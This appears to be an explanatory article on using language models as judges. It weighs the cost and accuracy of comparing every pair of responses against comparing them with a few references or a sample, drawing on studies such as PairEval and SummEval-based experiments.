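# Comparing every pair of responses or only a sample when a language model is the judge: what the extra cost buys

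## How pairwise judgements become scores, and how the calls add up

Developers use language models to grade summaries, stories and chatbot replies written by other language models, so that they don't have to pay people to read every one. This practice is called LLM-as-a-judge. Some judges score one response at a time. Others pick the better of two responses, and each response's score is calculated from many such picks. In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) argued for comparing pairs because people often find it easier to choose between two texts than to score one. Their results with models of moderate size supported this approach. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with human ratings of coherence, FlanT5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, reached 14.5 when it scored summaries one at a time and 51.2 when it compared them in pairs.

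Sixteen summaries form 120 pairs, and a thousand stories form nearly half a million, so comparing every pair can take a lot of computation. For a set of M responses that need scores, exhaustive comparison compares each response with every other. Reference comparison compares each one with the same N fixed responses, called references, and never with the rest of the set. Partial comparison compares only some of the pairs within the set and estimates scores from those. Reference and partial comparison take much less computation than exhaustive comparison, but how much accuracy they lose is disputed.

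### What one call returns

A judge call is one prompt containing one pair of responses in one order. A typical prompt, used by Liusie and colleagues, gives the source passage and two summaries, labelled "Summary A" and "Summary B", then asks which summary is more consistent relative to the passage. Judging coherence instead requires replacing "consistent" with "coherent" and making a new set of calls. *PairEval* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring dialogue replies, compares each reply with reference replies from unrelated conversations. Its prompt therefore contains two conversations, each with its own history, and the judge answers "A" or "B".

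A language model does not produce that answer directly. It first assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Anyone with access to those probabilities can read off the two that matter and rescale them:

p = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" 0.36, the other 0.10 goes to irrelevant words, and p is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. Several tokens can express the same verdict, such as "A" with and without a leading space. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens on each side before dividing. It does this for yes-or-no verdicts, but the same arithmetic works for pairs.

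The judge's token probabilities are often unavailable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that most of the providers did not expose them. One commercial API examined in *Auditing the Judge* returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely label can be missing. Without the probabilities, one can run the judge on the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and use the share of answers that favour each response. This estimate is noisy. If the true p is 0.60, an estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.15, and a single answer gives only 0 or 1.

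How much a judge's probabilities add to its bare verdict depends on whether it reasons first. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared taking the judge's most likely verdict with averaging all its possible verdicts, weighted by probability. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, which included scoring single responses as well as comparing pairs. But when GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning before choosing between two responses, the standard deviation of its verdict on one benchmark fell from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, which left very little variation to average. Three smaller judges compared pairs more accurately when they reasoned first, so skipping the reasoning to preserve that variation is not always better.

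### From calls to a score

Two rules turn a response's comparisons into a score. The win ratio is the share of its comparisons that it wins, where a win means p above 0.5. The average probability is the mean of p over the same comparisons. Suppose a response meets three opponents and gets probabilities of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.45, while a rival gets 0.95, 0.90 and 0.45. Both win two of their three comparisons, so both have a win ratio of 0.67, but their average probabilities are 0.53 and 0.77.

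With three comparisons per response, the win ratio can take only four values, so a few hundred responses will produce many ties. Ties become less common as comparisons are added. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, tested both rules with five judges on news summaries. Once a judge had compared every pair, the two rules differed by less than one point in their agreement with human ratings. A third option, the Bradley-Terry model, estimates each response's strength from which responses beat which, and is useful mainly when many pairs have not been compared.

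### Checking the scores against people

These scores have no natural unit, so researchers test them by correlating them with human ratings of the same responses. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to ranks, so only the order counts. Both run from −1 to 1, and papers often multiply them by 100. As *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) points out, two variables that always rise together have a perfect Spearman correlation even if their Pearson correlation is lower.

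This matters for anyone weighing the value of extra comparisons, because the extra comparisons can move one number and leave the other where it was. Take five invented responses:

| Response | Human rating | Score from few comparisons | Score from many comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| W | 2 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| X | 3 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Y | 4 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Z | 5 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
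| **Pearson** | | **75** | **95** |
| **Spearman** | | **90** | **90** |

Both columns rank the five responses in the same order, with W and X the wrong way round, so Spearman stays at 90. Pearson rises by 20 points because the second column spreads out four responses that the first puts close together near zero. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. On one dialogue set, going from one reference to three raised Pearson from 64.5 to 70.8 and Spearman from 72.1 to 72.2. The extra calls barely helped with picking the best reply, but they helped a good deal with measuring the size of the differences, which someone might need to set a pass mark.

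Four sources of human ratings supply most of the evidence on how many comparisons a judge needs:

- SummEval, from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, according to *WIDAR* (2022).
- TopicalChat has 60 dialogue contexts with six responses each.
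- HANNA, from Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, has 1,056 stories: for each of 96 prompts, one by a person and ten by different systems. Three readers rated each story on six qualities.
- The 300-response dialogue sets are ConvAI2-USR, ConvAI2-GRADE and DailyDialog-GRADE, in which people rated chatbot replies to given conversations.

The human ratings are themselves unreliable. In HANNA, the reliability of the three readers' average rating ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity, where 1 would be perfect. No judge could score near 100 against these ratings, however many comparisons it made.

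A correlation also depends on how the responses are grouped. On SummEval, one can compute it among the 16 summaries of each article and average over the 100 articles, or pool all 1,600 summaries. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, ranked 32 automatic metrics on SummEval under 12 such schemes, and no two schemes produced the same ranking. Changing the grouping altered the ranking more than changing the correlation coefficient. Another option is to average each system's scores first and correlate the averages, but this can hide how poorly a judge ranks summaries of the same source. When Llama2-chat-7B marked podcast summaries one at a time, Liusie and colleagues measured a correlation of 88.5 between systems but only 2.6 among the summaries of a single podcast. When the same model compared summaries in pairs, the first correlation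 was almost unchanged at 88.2, while the second rose to 37.4.

When summaries are compared only with others of the same article, the fair test is the correlation within that article. A win ratio of 0.5 means that a summary ranks around the middle of the 16 for its article, and it can mean a different quality for another article. Dialogue papers that use references usually compute the correlation over the whole dataset, which is a different task, so the two kinds of correlation can't be compared directly.

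### Position bias and the second order

A judge should prefer the same response whichever order the two appear in. In tests on 1,120 pairs of answers, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order changed which response the judge preferred in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. Some of these changes may be inconsistency on close calls. Position bias is the systematic part, a tendency to favour either the first or the second response regardless of quality.

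The usual measure of position bias is how often the first response wins when every pair is judged in both orders. An unbiased judge would score 0.5. On MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers with human verdicts, Norman and colleagues measured distances from 0.5 that ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models were less biased as a group, but GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was still 0.083 away. Asking again in the same order doesn't remove the bias. Qwen 3 8B, the most biased of the 21 judges, repeated its verdicts with a reliability of 0.992.

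Position bias depends on the texts being compared as well as on the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.041 from even on MT-Bench. On SummEval, however, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which the model's answer was inconsistent between the two orders. In 794 of them it chose whichever text came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. The most likely explanation is that many summaries of the same news story are similar in quality, since *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is most pronounced between such responses. Exhaustive comparison includes all of those close pairs, so it is more exposed to the bias than a low overall figure for the judge would suggest.

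The standard defence against position bias is to run each pair in both orders and average. If p₁ is the probability that response i is judged better when it comes first, and p₂ the probability when it comes second, its score against that opponent is (p₁ + p₂)/2. Neither response then gains from its position, but the average can still differ from the score an unbiased judge would give. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) model the log-odds of a verdict as the difference in quality between the two responses plus or minus a fixed amount for position. Suppose the quality difference is 1 in favour of i and the amount for position is 3. Response i then gets 0.98 when it comes first and 0.12 when it comes second, for an average of 0.55. Without the bias it would get 0.73. The win ratio is even less accurate, because i has one win and one loss and so shows no advantage.

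Liusie and colleagues showed how much this loss can matter. They ran every pair in both orders, then also shifted the threshold for a win until the response shown first won half the time. For the larger FlanT5 model, which was heavily biased, the shift raised the correlation with human ratings of continuity in TopicalChat from 42.2 to 59.5 with no extra calls. The other three judges gained 1.2 points or less on average.

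Running each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls, and the benefit varies. It may be small when each response is compared with fixed references, because always putting the scored response first gives every response the same bonus. Park and colleagues tested their trained judge on TopicalChat with one reference. Spearman correlation was 73.2 with the scored reply always first, 70.6 with it always second and 72.1 with both orders averaged. Averaging did improve Pearson correlation, to 64.5 from 57.7 and 62.6. When the responses in a set are compared with each other, another option is to run each pair once and estimate the position bias from the results. Cai and colleagues prove that their model can separate bias from quality even when no pair appears in both orders, provided the comparisons link all the responses and the orders do not cancel out around every loop of comparisons.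 Most published protocols still run both orders.

### Counting the calls

Each of M responses has M − 1 possible opponents, so M(M − 1) counts every pair twice. Exhaustive comparison therefore takes M(M − 1)/2 calls if the judge sees each pair in one order, and M(M − 1) if it sees both orders. Reference comparison takes N calls per response in one order, for a total of NM, or 2NM in both orders.

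| Responses (M) | Exhaustive, both orders | Three references, both orders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 (one SummEval article) | 240 | 96 | 2.5 |
| 300 (one dialogue set) | 89,700 | 1,800 | 50 |
| 1,056 (all of HANNA) | 1,114,080 | 6,336 | 176 |

Comparing responses with references takes fewer calls than exhaustive comparison when 2NM is less than M(M − 1), that is, when N is less than (M − 1)/2. If both schemes use only one order, both totals halve and the threshold stays the same. The threshold rises to M − 1 only if the references run in one order while the exhaustive scheme runs in both. For the 16 summaries of one article, using up to seven references takes fewer calls than exhaustive comparison. For the six replies to one TopicalChat context, three references take 36 calls in both orders, while comparing every pair of replies takes 30.

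The threshold is half of M − 1 because a comparison between two of the M responses counts towards both their scores, while a comparison with a reference counts towards only one. If each response is compared with k opponents in both orders, this takes kM calls when the opponents come from the set and 2kM when they are references. For the same number of calls as three references need, a partial scheme can compare each response with six others. References are more competitive when responses arrive one at a time. In both orders, comparing a new response with all 300 in an existing set takes 600 calls, but comparing it with three references takes only six.

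The number of calls grows with the square of the set size, and the size of the set is partly a choice. Comparing every pair in SummEval takes 24,000 calls for one quality, because its 1,600 summaries fall into 100 separate sets. HANNA would take 10,560 calls if the judge compared only the 11 stories written for the same prompt. Liusie and colleagues treated all the stories as one pool, which would take over a million calls, and they sampled 200,000 comparisons instead of running them all. TopicalChat needs 1,800 calls as 60 sets of six and would need 129,240 as a single set of 360.

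The price of a call also varies. Providers charge by the token, and since a verdict is short, nearly all the cost comes from what the judge reads. Norman and colleagues list prices from $0.15 to $5.00 per million input tokens for their 21 judges in April 2026. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) puts the assessment of a single SummEval summary at about 1,000 tokens, and a pair adds only one more summary. At 1,000 tokens a call, exhaustive comparison of SummEval on one quality would cost between $3.60 and $120. The full HANNA pool would cost between about $170 and $5,600, compared with $1 to $32 for three references. A judge that writes out its reasoning first costs more because providers also charge for output tokens.

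Prompt caching can lower the price. Providers that offer it store their processing of a prompt's opening and charge less when a later prompt starts with the same text. All 240 calls for one SummEval article can open with the article, which leaves only the instructions and two short summaries at full price. Reference comparison across different conversations has less repeated text to cache. The reference can be part of the repeated opening only when it comes before the response under test. In the other order, the repeated text ends where that response begins.

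## The case for comparing every response with every other

Exhaustive comparison prevents a response from getting a high score by facing only weak opponents. When a judge compares all 16 summaries of an article with each other, each summary faces the other 15. With only three randomly chosen opponents, a mediocre summary might face the three worst in the set and win every time. Comparing every response with the same references also avoids this kind of luck, but it requires someone to choose the references, and a different choice might give different scores.

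### Why the scoring rule hardly matters

When every pair is compared, the rule for turning comparisons into scores also makes little difference. In *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie and colleagues tried two rules besides the win ratio, the average probability and Bradley-Terry. One is a soft version of Bradley-Terry, which counts a probability of 0.7 as seven-tenths of a win. The other is a Gaussian model, which treats p − 0.5 as a noisy measurement of the difference in quality between two responses. The table gives each rule's Spearman correlation with human ratings after all 240 comparisons for each SummEval article, averaged over the four qualities.

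| Judge | Win ratio | Bradley-Terry | Average probability | Soft Bradley-Terry | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 27.8 | 27.9 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| Llama2-13B | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.1 | 38.1 | 37.7 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| FlanT5-3B | 43.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 |
| FlanT5-11B | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

With all 240 comparisons, a judge's result varied by at most 0.7 points depending on the rule, while results differed by up to 16 points between judges. With only 48 comparisons, FlanT5-3B's result varied by more than eight points depending on the rule.

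Much of this agreement is a matter of arithmetic. Bradley-Terry gives each response i a strength sᵢ and predicts that it will beat response j with probability σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the best-fitting solution, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, wᵢ. With one comparison per pair, that means:

wᵢ = Σ σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), summed over every j other than i

Since σ(0) = ½, adding ½ to both sides adds the missing term for response i against itself, so the sum on the right now runs over the whole set. The right side is then the same increasing function of sᵢ for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a greater strength, so Bradley-Terry ranks the responses exactly as the win ratio does. (The gap of 0.1 for Llama2-7B presumably comes from the approximate fitting.) If wᵢ is instead the sum of a response's probabilities, the same argument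 shows that soft Bradley-Terry ranks responses by average probability.

The Gaussian model chooses the strengths that make the squared errors, (sᵢ − sⱼ − (pᵢⱼ − 0.5))², as small as possible in total. When every pair is present and the strengths average zero, the solution is:

sᵢ = ((M − 1)/M) × (average probability of i − 0.5)

This is the average probability on a different scale, so its Pearson and Spearman correlations must be the same as those of the average probability. The only choice in the table that could change the results is whether to count wins or average probabilities, and it made little difference. Someone who has run every pair can therefore take a simple mean instead of fitting a model. The proof doesn't hold when pairs are missing, because each response then has its own set of opponents and the sum is no longer the same function for every response.

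### The original evidence against direct scoring

Comparing every pair is worth the extra calls only if comparisons work better than direct scores, which take one call per response. Liusie and colleagues provided the first evidence that they do in 2023. They used SummEval, TopicalChat, 179 podcasts with 15 summaries each, and WebNLG, which has 223 small sets of facts with eight descriptions of each. Six open models with between 220 million and 13 billion parameters each compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers ranked the texts by win ratio. Each model also scored every text from 1 to 10. The researchers used two wordings of each prompt and averaged the results.

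The SummEval experiments also include G-Eval, a stronger form of direct scoring. It gives the judge detailed instructions, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. The table shows Spearman correlations for coherence and for the average of all four qualities. It leaves out the smallest model, whose correlations were close to zero under both kinds of direct scoring.

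| Judge | Coherence: 1–10 score | Coherence: G-Eval | Coherence: all pairs | Average: 1–10 score | Average: G-Eval | Average: all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-770M | −3.6 | 8.5 | 29.8 | −1.7 | 13.7 | 28.0 |
| FlanT5-3B | 14.5 | 10.5 | 51.2 | 13.4 | 18.3 | 43.9 |
| FlanT5-11B | 0.7 | 19.2 | 44.2 | 5.2 | 26.3 | 38.8 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 8.6 | 28.2 | 27.9 | 6.8 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 9.9 | 53.2 | 40.9 | 6.8 | 35.4 | 39.2 |

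Comparison beat the plain 1–10 score for every judge and quality in the table. It also beat G-Eval in 16 of the 20 combinations of judge and quality. The four in which G-Eval did better all had Llama2 judges, and its widest margin was on coherence, at 53.2 to 40.9. With Llama2-chat-7B, the two methods performed equally well on average, although G-Eval needed 16 calls per article and comparison needed 240.

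The plain 1–10 score was a weak baseline. Each summary's win ratio came from 30 calls, while its direct score was a single number that the model sampled with a good deal of randomness. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of asking a different kind of question from the effect of asking more times. Larger models could already score well directly. ChatGPT's direct scores, with more detailed prompts, had an average correlation of about 43 over the four qualities. This was roughly level with FlanT5-3B's comparisons, so in 2023 comparison let a small open model match the direct scores of a much larger one.

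Comparison also did much worse than direct scoring in some cases. When FlanT5-3B judged whether WebNLG descriptions matched their facts, direct scoring reached 38.5 and comparison only 12.8. Position bias is the likely reason. The model chose whichever description came first in 85% to 89% of these comparisons, so most pairs, judged in both orders, ended with one win for each description.

### Whether the advantage has lasted

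Direct scoring has improved since 2023, largely because researchers found a way to break ties. A judge that scores from 1 to 9 often gives two responses the same score. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one response is known to be preferred, Wang and colleagues found ties in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, breaks these ties, as in G-Eval. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

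GPT-4o still did better when it compared the two responses, at 90.5%. The three smaller judges did not. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reached at most 76.8% with both responses in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that only more capable judges can make use of the second response. In 2023, by contrast, comparison seemed most useful for small models. Their results on MT-Bench were less clear, since comparison worked better there for GPT-4o and two of the three smaller judges.

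The most direct test of pairwise comparison against direct scoring uses political texts. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to measure fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Comparison beat plain direct scores, which bunched around a few numbers, but probability-weighted direct scores matched or beat comparison. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-72B's direct scores reached Spearman correlations of 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 with human scores on the three tasks, against 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56 for its comparisons. The human scores came from people's choices between pairs, which if anything favoured comparison.

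Comparison's one advantage there was that its scores were numerically closer to the human ones on two of the three tasks. Its typical error was 0.16 for fear of immigration, against 0.20 for direct scoring, and 0.19 for grandstanding, against 0.29 for direct scoring. Direct scoring put the texts in a better order but spaced them less accurately, so someone who needs to know how far apart two texts are might still prefer comparisons.

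The strongest recent result in favour of comparison comes from essay marking. *LCES* (Shibata and Miyamura, 2025) tested five judges on two collections of student essays, ASAP and TOEFL11. It measured agreement with human marks by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. GPT-4o's comparisons reached 0.653 on ASAP and 0.645 on TOEFL11, while its direct marks reached 0.509 and 0.238. A stronger direct method, which marks several traits separately and combines them, raised GPT-4o's direct score on TOEFL11 to 0.532. With Mistral-7B on TOEFL11, that method reached 0.594, higher than the 0.536 from comparison.

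Some of the gain may come from better use of the marking scale. Shibata and Miyamura stretched the comparison scores to fill the scale before measuring agreement, and kappa is lower for a judge that ranks essays well but marks them all too harshly. They also trained a small neural network on the essay texts to turn the verdicts into scores, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of comparing.

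The other recent studies are smaller. In *MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared 20 automatically written market reports with one another. The resulting scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.60 with the average of two human reviewers, but with only 20 reports, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.82. When the same model scored the reports individually, most scores fell between 6.5 and 8.25 out of 10, so Koshkin and colleagues preferred comparisons.

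Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, tested newer judges on answers to questions about Romanian government documents. They used 100 pairs for each quality and checked how often the judge preferred the same answer as people did:

| Judge and language | Relevance: comparing | Relevance: direct | Faithfulness: comparing | Faithfulness: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
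| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Romanian | 90% | 83% | 85% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Romanian | 80% | 83% | 81% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, English | 73% | 69% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, English | 92% | 89% | 92% | 90% |

Most of these gaps are three points (three pairs in 100) or less. The large advantage that comparison had in 2023 does not appear in these results. In software engineering, *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that judges' comparisons were neither accurate nor consistent.

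Direct scoring has caught up with pairwise comparison on some tasks but not others, which weakens the case for a method whose calls grow quadratically with the number of responses. For a 300-response dialogue set, good direct scores take 300 calls, while exhaustive comparison takes nearly 90,000. It makes sense to try both methods on a small sample with human ratings before making the extra calls. The case for comparison is stronger when the judge's token probabilities are unavailable, as they are from most commercial providers, because the simplest way to avoid ties in direct scores depends on them.

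Even where comparing responses works better than scoring them directly, that doesn't show that every pair is needed. Shibata and Miyamura sampled 5,000 pairs. To measure grandstanding, Licht and colleagues used 38,348 of the 6.1 million possible pairs, and when they doubled the number of pairs used to measure fear of immigration, the results barely changed. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT-3.5 ranked exam questions by difficulty much better by comparing them (a correlation of 40.4) than by scoring them (18.3). The paper still recommends comparing only some of the pairs when there are hundreds of questions.

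### Where the sets stay small

The results from 2023 provide little evidence about large sets. Liusie and colleagues tested no set with more than 16 responses and warned that comparing every pair in larger sets can take a prohibitive amount of computation. But many uses involve no more than 16 responses. In best-of-n selection, for example, a developer generates several answers to one prompt and shows the user only the best. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 12 calls for four answers and 56 for eight. None of these calls depends on the result of another, so they can all run at the same time. A service that does this for every prompt may still make many calls, but the total grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

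Ties also do the most damage in small sets, because the developer needs a single winner. *V₁* (2026) describes a programming problem for which a small model generated and scored 16 solutions. Twelve received 10 out of 10, and the one it selected was too slow on large inputs. Comparing the solutions in pairs revealed the difference.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of ties on a larger scale, with GPT-5 judging 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Direct scores from 0 to 100 tied in 59.8% of the pairs, while comparisons tied in 3.9%. Recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge's choice achieves, was 21.1% with direct scores and 61.2% with comparisons. In the pairs where direct scores tied but the reference labels favored one answer, GPT-5 picked the better answer 78.5% of the time when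 it compared the two.

Landesberg's own test favored scoring answers directly, despite what seems a strong case for comparing every pair in small sets. With four answers per prompt, GPT-5 recovered 68.6% when it compared all six pairs and 79.8% when it scored the four answers directly. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% and 26.2%, respectively. Comparing pairs also used more than twice as many tokens.

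These figures come from small samples, 40 prompts for GPT-5 and 100 for GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5 did better with only four of the six comparisons (73.2%) than with all six, which suggests a good deal of noise. With six calls for four answers, the judge also saw each pair in only one order, so position bias could have affected the outcome. A test with all 12 calls and more prompts might give a different result. Still, direct scoring did better in the closest test of exhaustive comparison in its most natural use.

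Repeating the direct scores is another way to break ties. When Landesberg scored each response five times and took the mean, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, and the judge picked the best response 51.4% of the time, up from 48.4%. That took 20 calls per prompt, more than the 12 needed to compare every pair in both orders. Scoring M responses R times each takes RM calls, while exhaustive comparison takes M(M − 1), so comparison takes fewer calls when M − 1 is less than R. With five repeats, this is true for sets of up to five responses. However, each comparison uses more input tokens because its prompt contains two responses.

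Researchers who select from larger groups of answers have mostly looked for methods between direct scoring and exhaustive comparison. *V₁* compares the better-scoring candidates with each other in a kind of tournament, and *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) combines a tournament with separate checks on several aspects of each answer. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) selects from 128 solutions using as much compute as it would take to score each one three times. That is enough for 384 direct scores, while exhaustive comparison in both orders would take 16,256 calls. With this much compute, scoring the solutions in random groups of four worked better than either direct scoring or the *V₁* tournament. Direct scoring had the larger systematic error, which suggests that seeing other solutions helps a judge recognise a correct one, even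 when it sees only a few of the other 127.

Comparing every pair also shows what is lost by comparing only a sample, which makes it useful even when it isn't economical. Liusie and colleagues ran all 240 comparisons for each SummEval article, then drew random subsets of the results 100 times to see how well fewer comparisons would have done. A developer who expects to judge thousands of similar sets of responses can first do the same on a few of them, then compare only a sample of pairs in the rest.

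## The case for a few reference responses

Comparing every response with the same few references gives them all the same opponents, and doubling the number of responses only doubles the number of judge calls. Comparing every pair would roughly quadruple the calls. It is harder to establish how much using only a few references reduces agreement with human ratings, because few researchers have run both schemes with the same judge on the same responses. Park and colleagues did so for chatbot replies, using their method PairEval.

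### How PairEval works

PairEval scores one chatbot reply at a time, given the conversation before it. Its judge is Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from 2023 that Park and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) to compare replies. Each training example contains a good reply and a bad one in random order, and the model learns to output the label of the good one.

The good reply is what a person said next in one of two public collections of conversations, DailyDialog and ConvAI2. Some of the bad replies are random lines from other conversations. Others are adversarial replies, which annotators wrote to reuse words from the conversation without making sense as the next line. In one example, a speaker says that the two friends need to talk about the latest episode of a show. The random reply asks for help translating a sentence, while the adversarial one suggests talking about it "after you get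 on the new gardening tips".

Scoring a reply then takes four steps:

1. Sample N conversations, with their human-written replies, from DailyDialog. These are the references. The standard setting is N = 3, and the same three serve for every reply in every test set.
2. Put the target conversation and one reference conversation in a prompt, and read off the probability that the target reply is the better one.
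3. Reverse the order, ask again and average the two probabilities.
4. Repeat with the other references and take the mean.

If a reply averages 0.25, 0.45 and 0.20 against the three references, its score is 0.30, and scoring it takes six judge calls. A score below 0.5 doesn't mean the reply is bad, since the references are things that people actually said.

The judge sees two replies from different conversations and decides which one better fits its own conversation. This is an odder task than choosing between two summaries of the same article, but it allows the same three texts to serve as references for any number of conversations.

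### One, two and three references

Park and colleagues tested PairEval on six sets of human-rated replies: TopicalChat, the three sets of 300, DailyDialog-Zhao (900 replies) and FED (375 replies). Each figure is the average of five runs with different references.

| Test set | Pearson, N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | Spearman, N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog-GRADE | 42.2 | 45.5 | 47.8 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 55.8 |
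| DailyDialog-Zhao | 57.0 | 60.8 | 62.9 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| ConvAI2-GRADE | 48.3 | 49.0 | 51.1 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| ConvAI2-USR | 61.3 | 66.3 | 66.5 | 70.9 | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| TopicalChat | 64.5 | 69.9 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 72.3 | 72.2 |
| FED | 46.2 | 50.6 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| **Average** | **53.3** | **57.0** | **58.5** | **62.9** | **63.1** | **63.1** |

Pearson correlation rises by about five points on average, while Spearman correlation hardly changes. This pattern is likely when every reply is compared with the same N references. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, so that a reply of strength s beats a reference of strength r with probability σ(s − r). A reply's score is then the mean of these N probabilities. Each probability rises with s, so the better of two replies gets the higher score whether N is 1 or 100.

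The spacing of the scores does depend on the references. For example, five replies with strengths 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 score 0.05, 0.12, 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73 against one reference of strength 3, so the weaker replies' scores are close together. Adding a second reference of strength 0 changes the scores to 0.27, 0.43, 0.57, 0.73 and 0.86, which are almost evenly spaced. A real judge also makes errors, and more references could average some of them out. The flat Spearman figures suggest that few of this judge's errors can be reduced this way.

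If one reference is enough to settle the order, the judge may not need a reference at all. Park and colleagues trained the same model on the same conversations to answer yes or no to whether a reply is a good one, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. DirectEval, as this version is called, takes one call per reply. Its average Spearman correlation was 61.8, against 63.1 for PairEval with three references and six calls. The whole gap comes from DailyDialog-GRADE, where DirectEval scored 45.1 and PairEval 55.8. On the other five sets, DirectEval was slightly ahead, averaging 65.1 to PairEval's 64.5.

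PairEval's advantage in Pearson correlation was larger, at 58.5 to 49.8. DirectEval's probabilities can bunch near 1. Two replies that Park and colleagues print as examples scored 0.99 and 0.98, although people ranked one in the top tenth of its set and the other below the middle. Stretching the top of the scale would need no extra calls and might recover some of the difference, but Park and colleagues did not try it. Comparisons may also be unnecessary with a stronger judge. On ConvAI2-GRADE, direct scores from Claude v1.3, a commercial model of 2023, reached 61.3 and 61.8, ahead of PairEval's 51.1 and 56.6.

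Comparison was better at detecting deliberately corrupted replies. When the researchers gave each method a human reply and a corrupted copy of it, PairEval preferred the original 96.2% of the time and DirectEval 88.2%. For replies corrupted with repetition, the figures were 98.4% and 71.9%. But PairEval saw the original and the copy in the same prompt, so these results support comparison in general more than the use of references. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found, in *The Comparative Trap*, that comparison strengthens a judge's existing biases, such as a preference for long answers and an authoritative tone. This drawback applies to comparison with references as well as exhaustive comparison.

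### Three references against every pair

For two of the sets with 300 replies, Park and colleagues also compared each reply with all 299 others. They tried taking references from the test set instead of using human-written replies from DailyDialog. The table gives the Pearson correlation and then the Spearman correlation for each scheme, and its call counts include both orders of each pair.

| Opponents | Calls | ConvAI2-USR | DailyDialog-GRADE |
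|---|---|---|---|
| One reference from DailyDialog | 600 | 61.3 / 70.9 | 42.2 / 56.1 |
| Three references from DailyDialog | 1,800 | 66.5 / 71.1 | 47.8 / 55.8 |
| Three references from the test set | 1,800 | 65.9 / 71.7 | 54.9 / 56.5 |
| All 299 other replies | 89,700 | 70.0 / 71.9 | 55.8 / 56.4 |

Exhaustive comparison takes about 50 times as many calls as three references. On ConvAI2-USR, the extra 87,900 calls add 3.5 points of Pearson correlation and 0.8 of Spearman. On DailyDialog-GRADE, they add 8.0 and 0.6. Going from one reference to three adds 5.2 and 5.6 points of Pearson for only 1,200 calls:

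| Points gained per 10,000 extra calls | ConvAI2-USR, Pearson | ConvAI2-USR, Spearman | DailyDialog-GRADE, Pearson | DailyDialog-GRADE, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From one reference to three | 43 | 1.7 | 47 | −2.5 |
| From three references to all pairs | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.07 |

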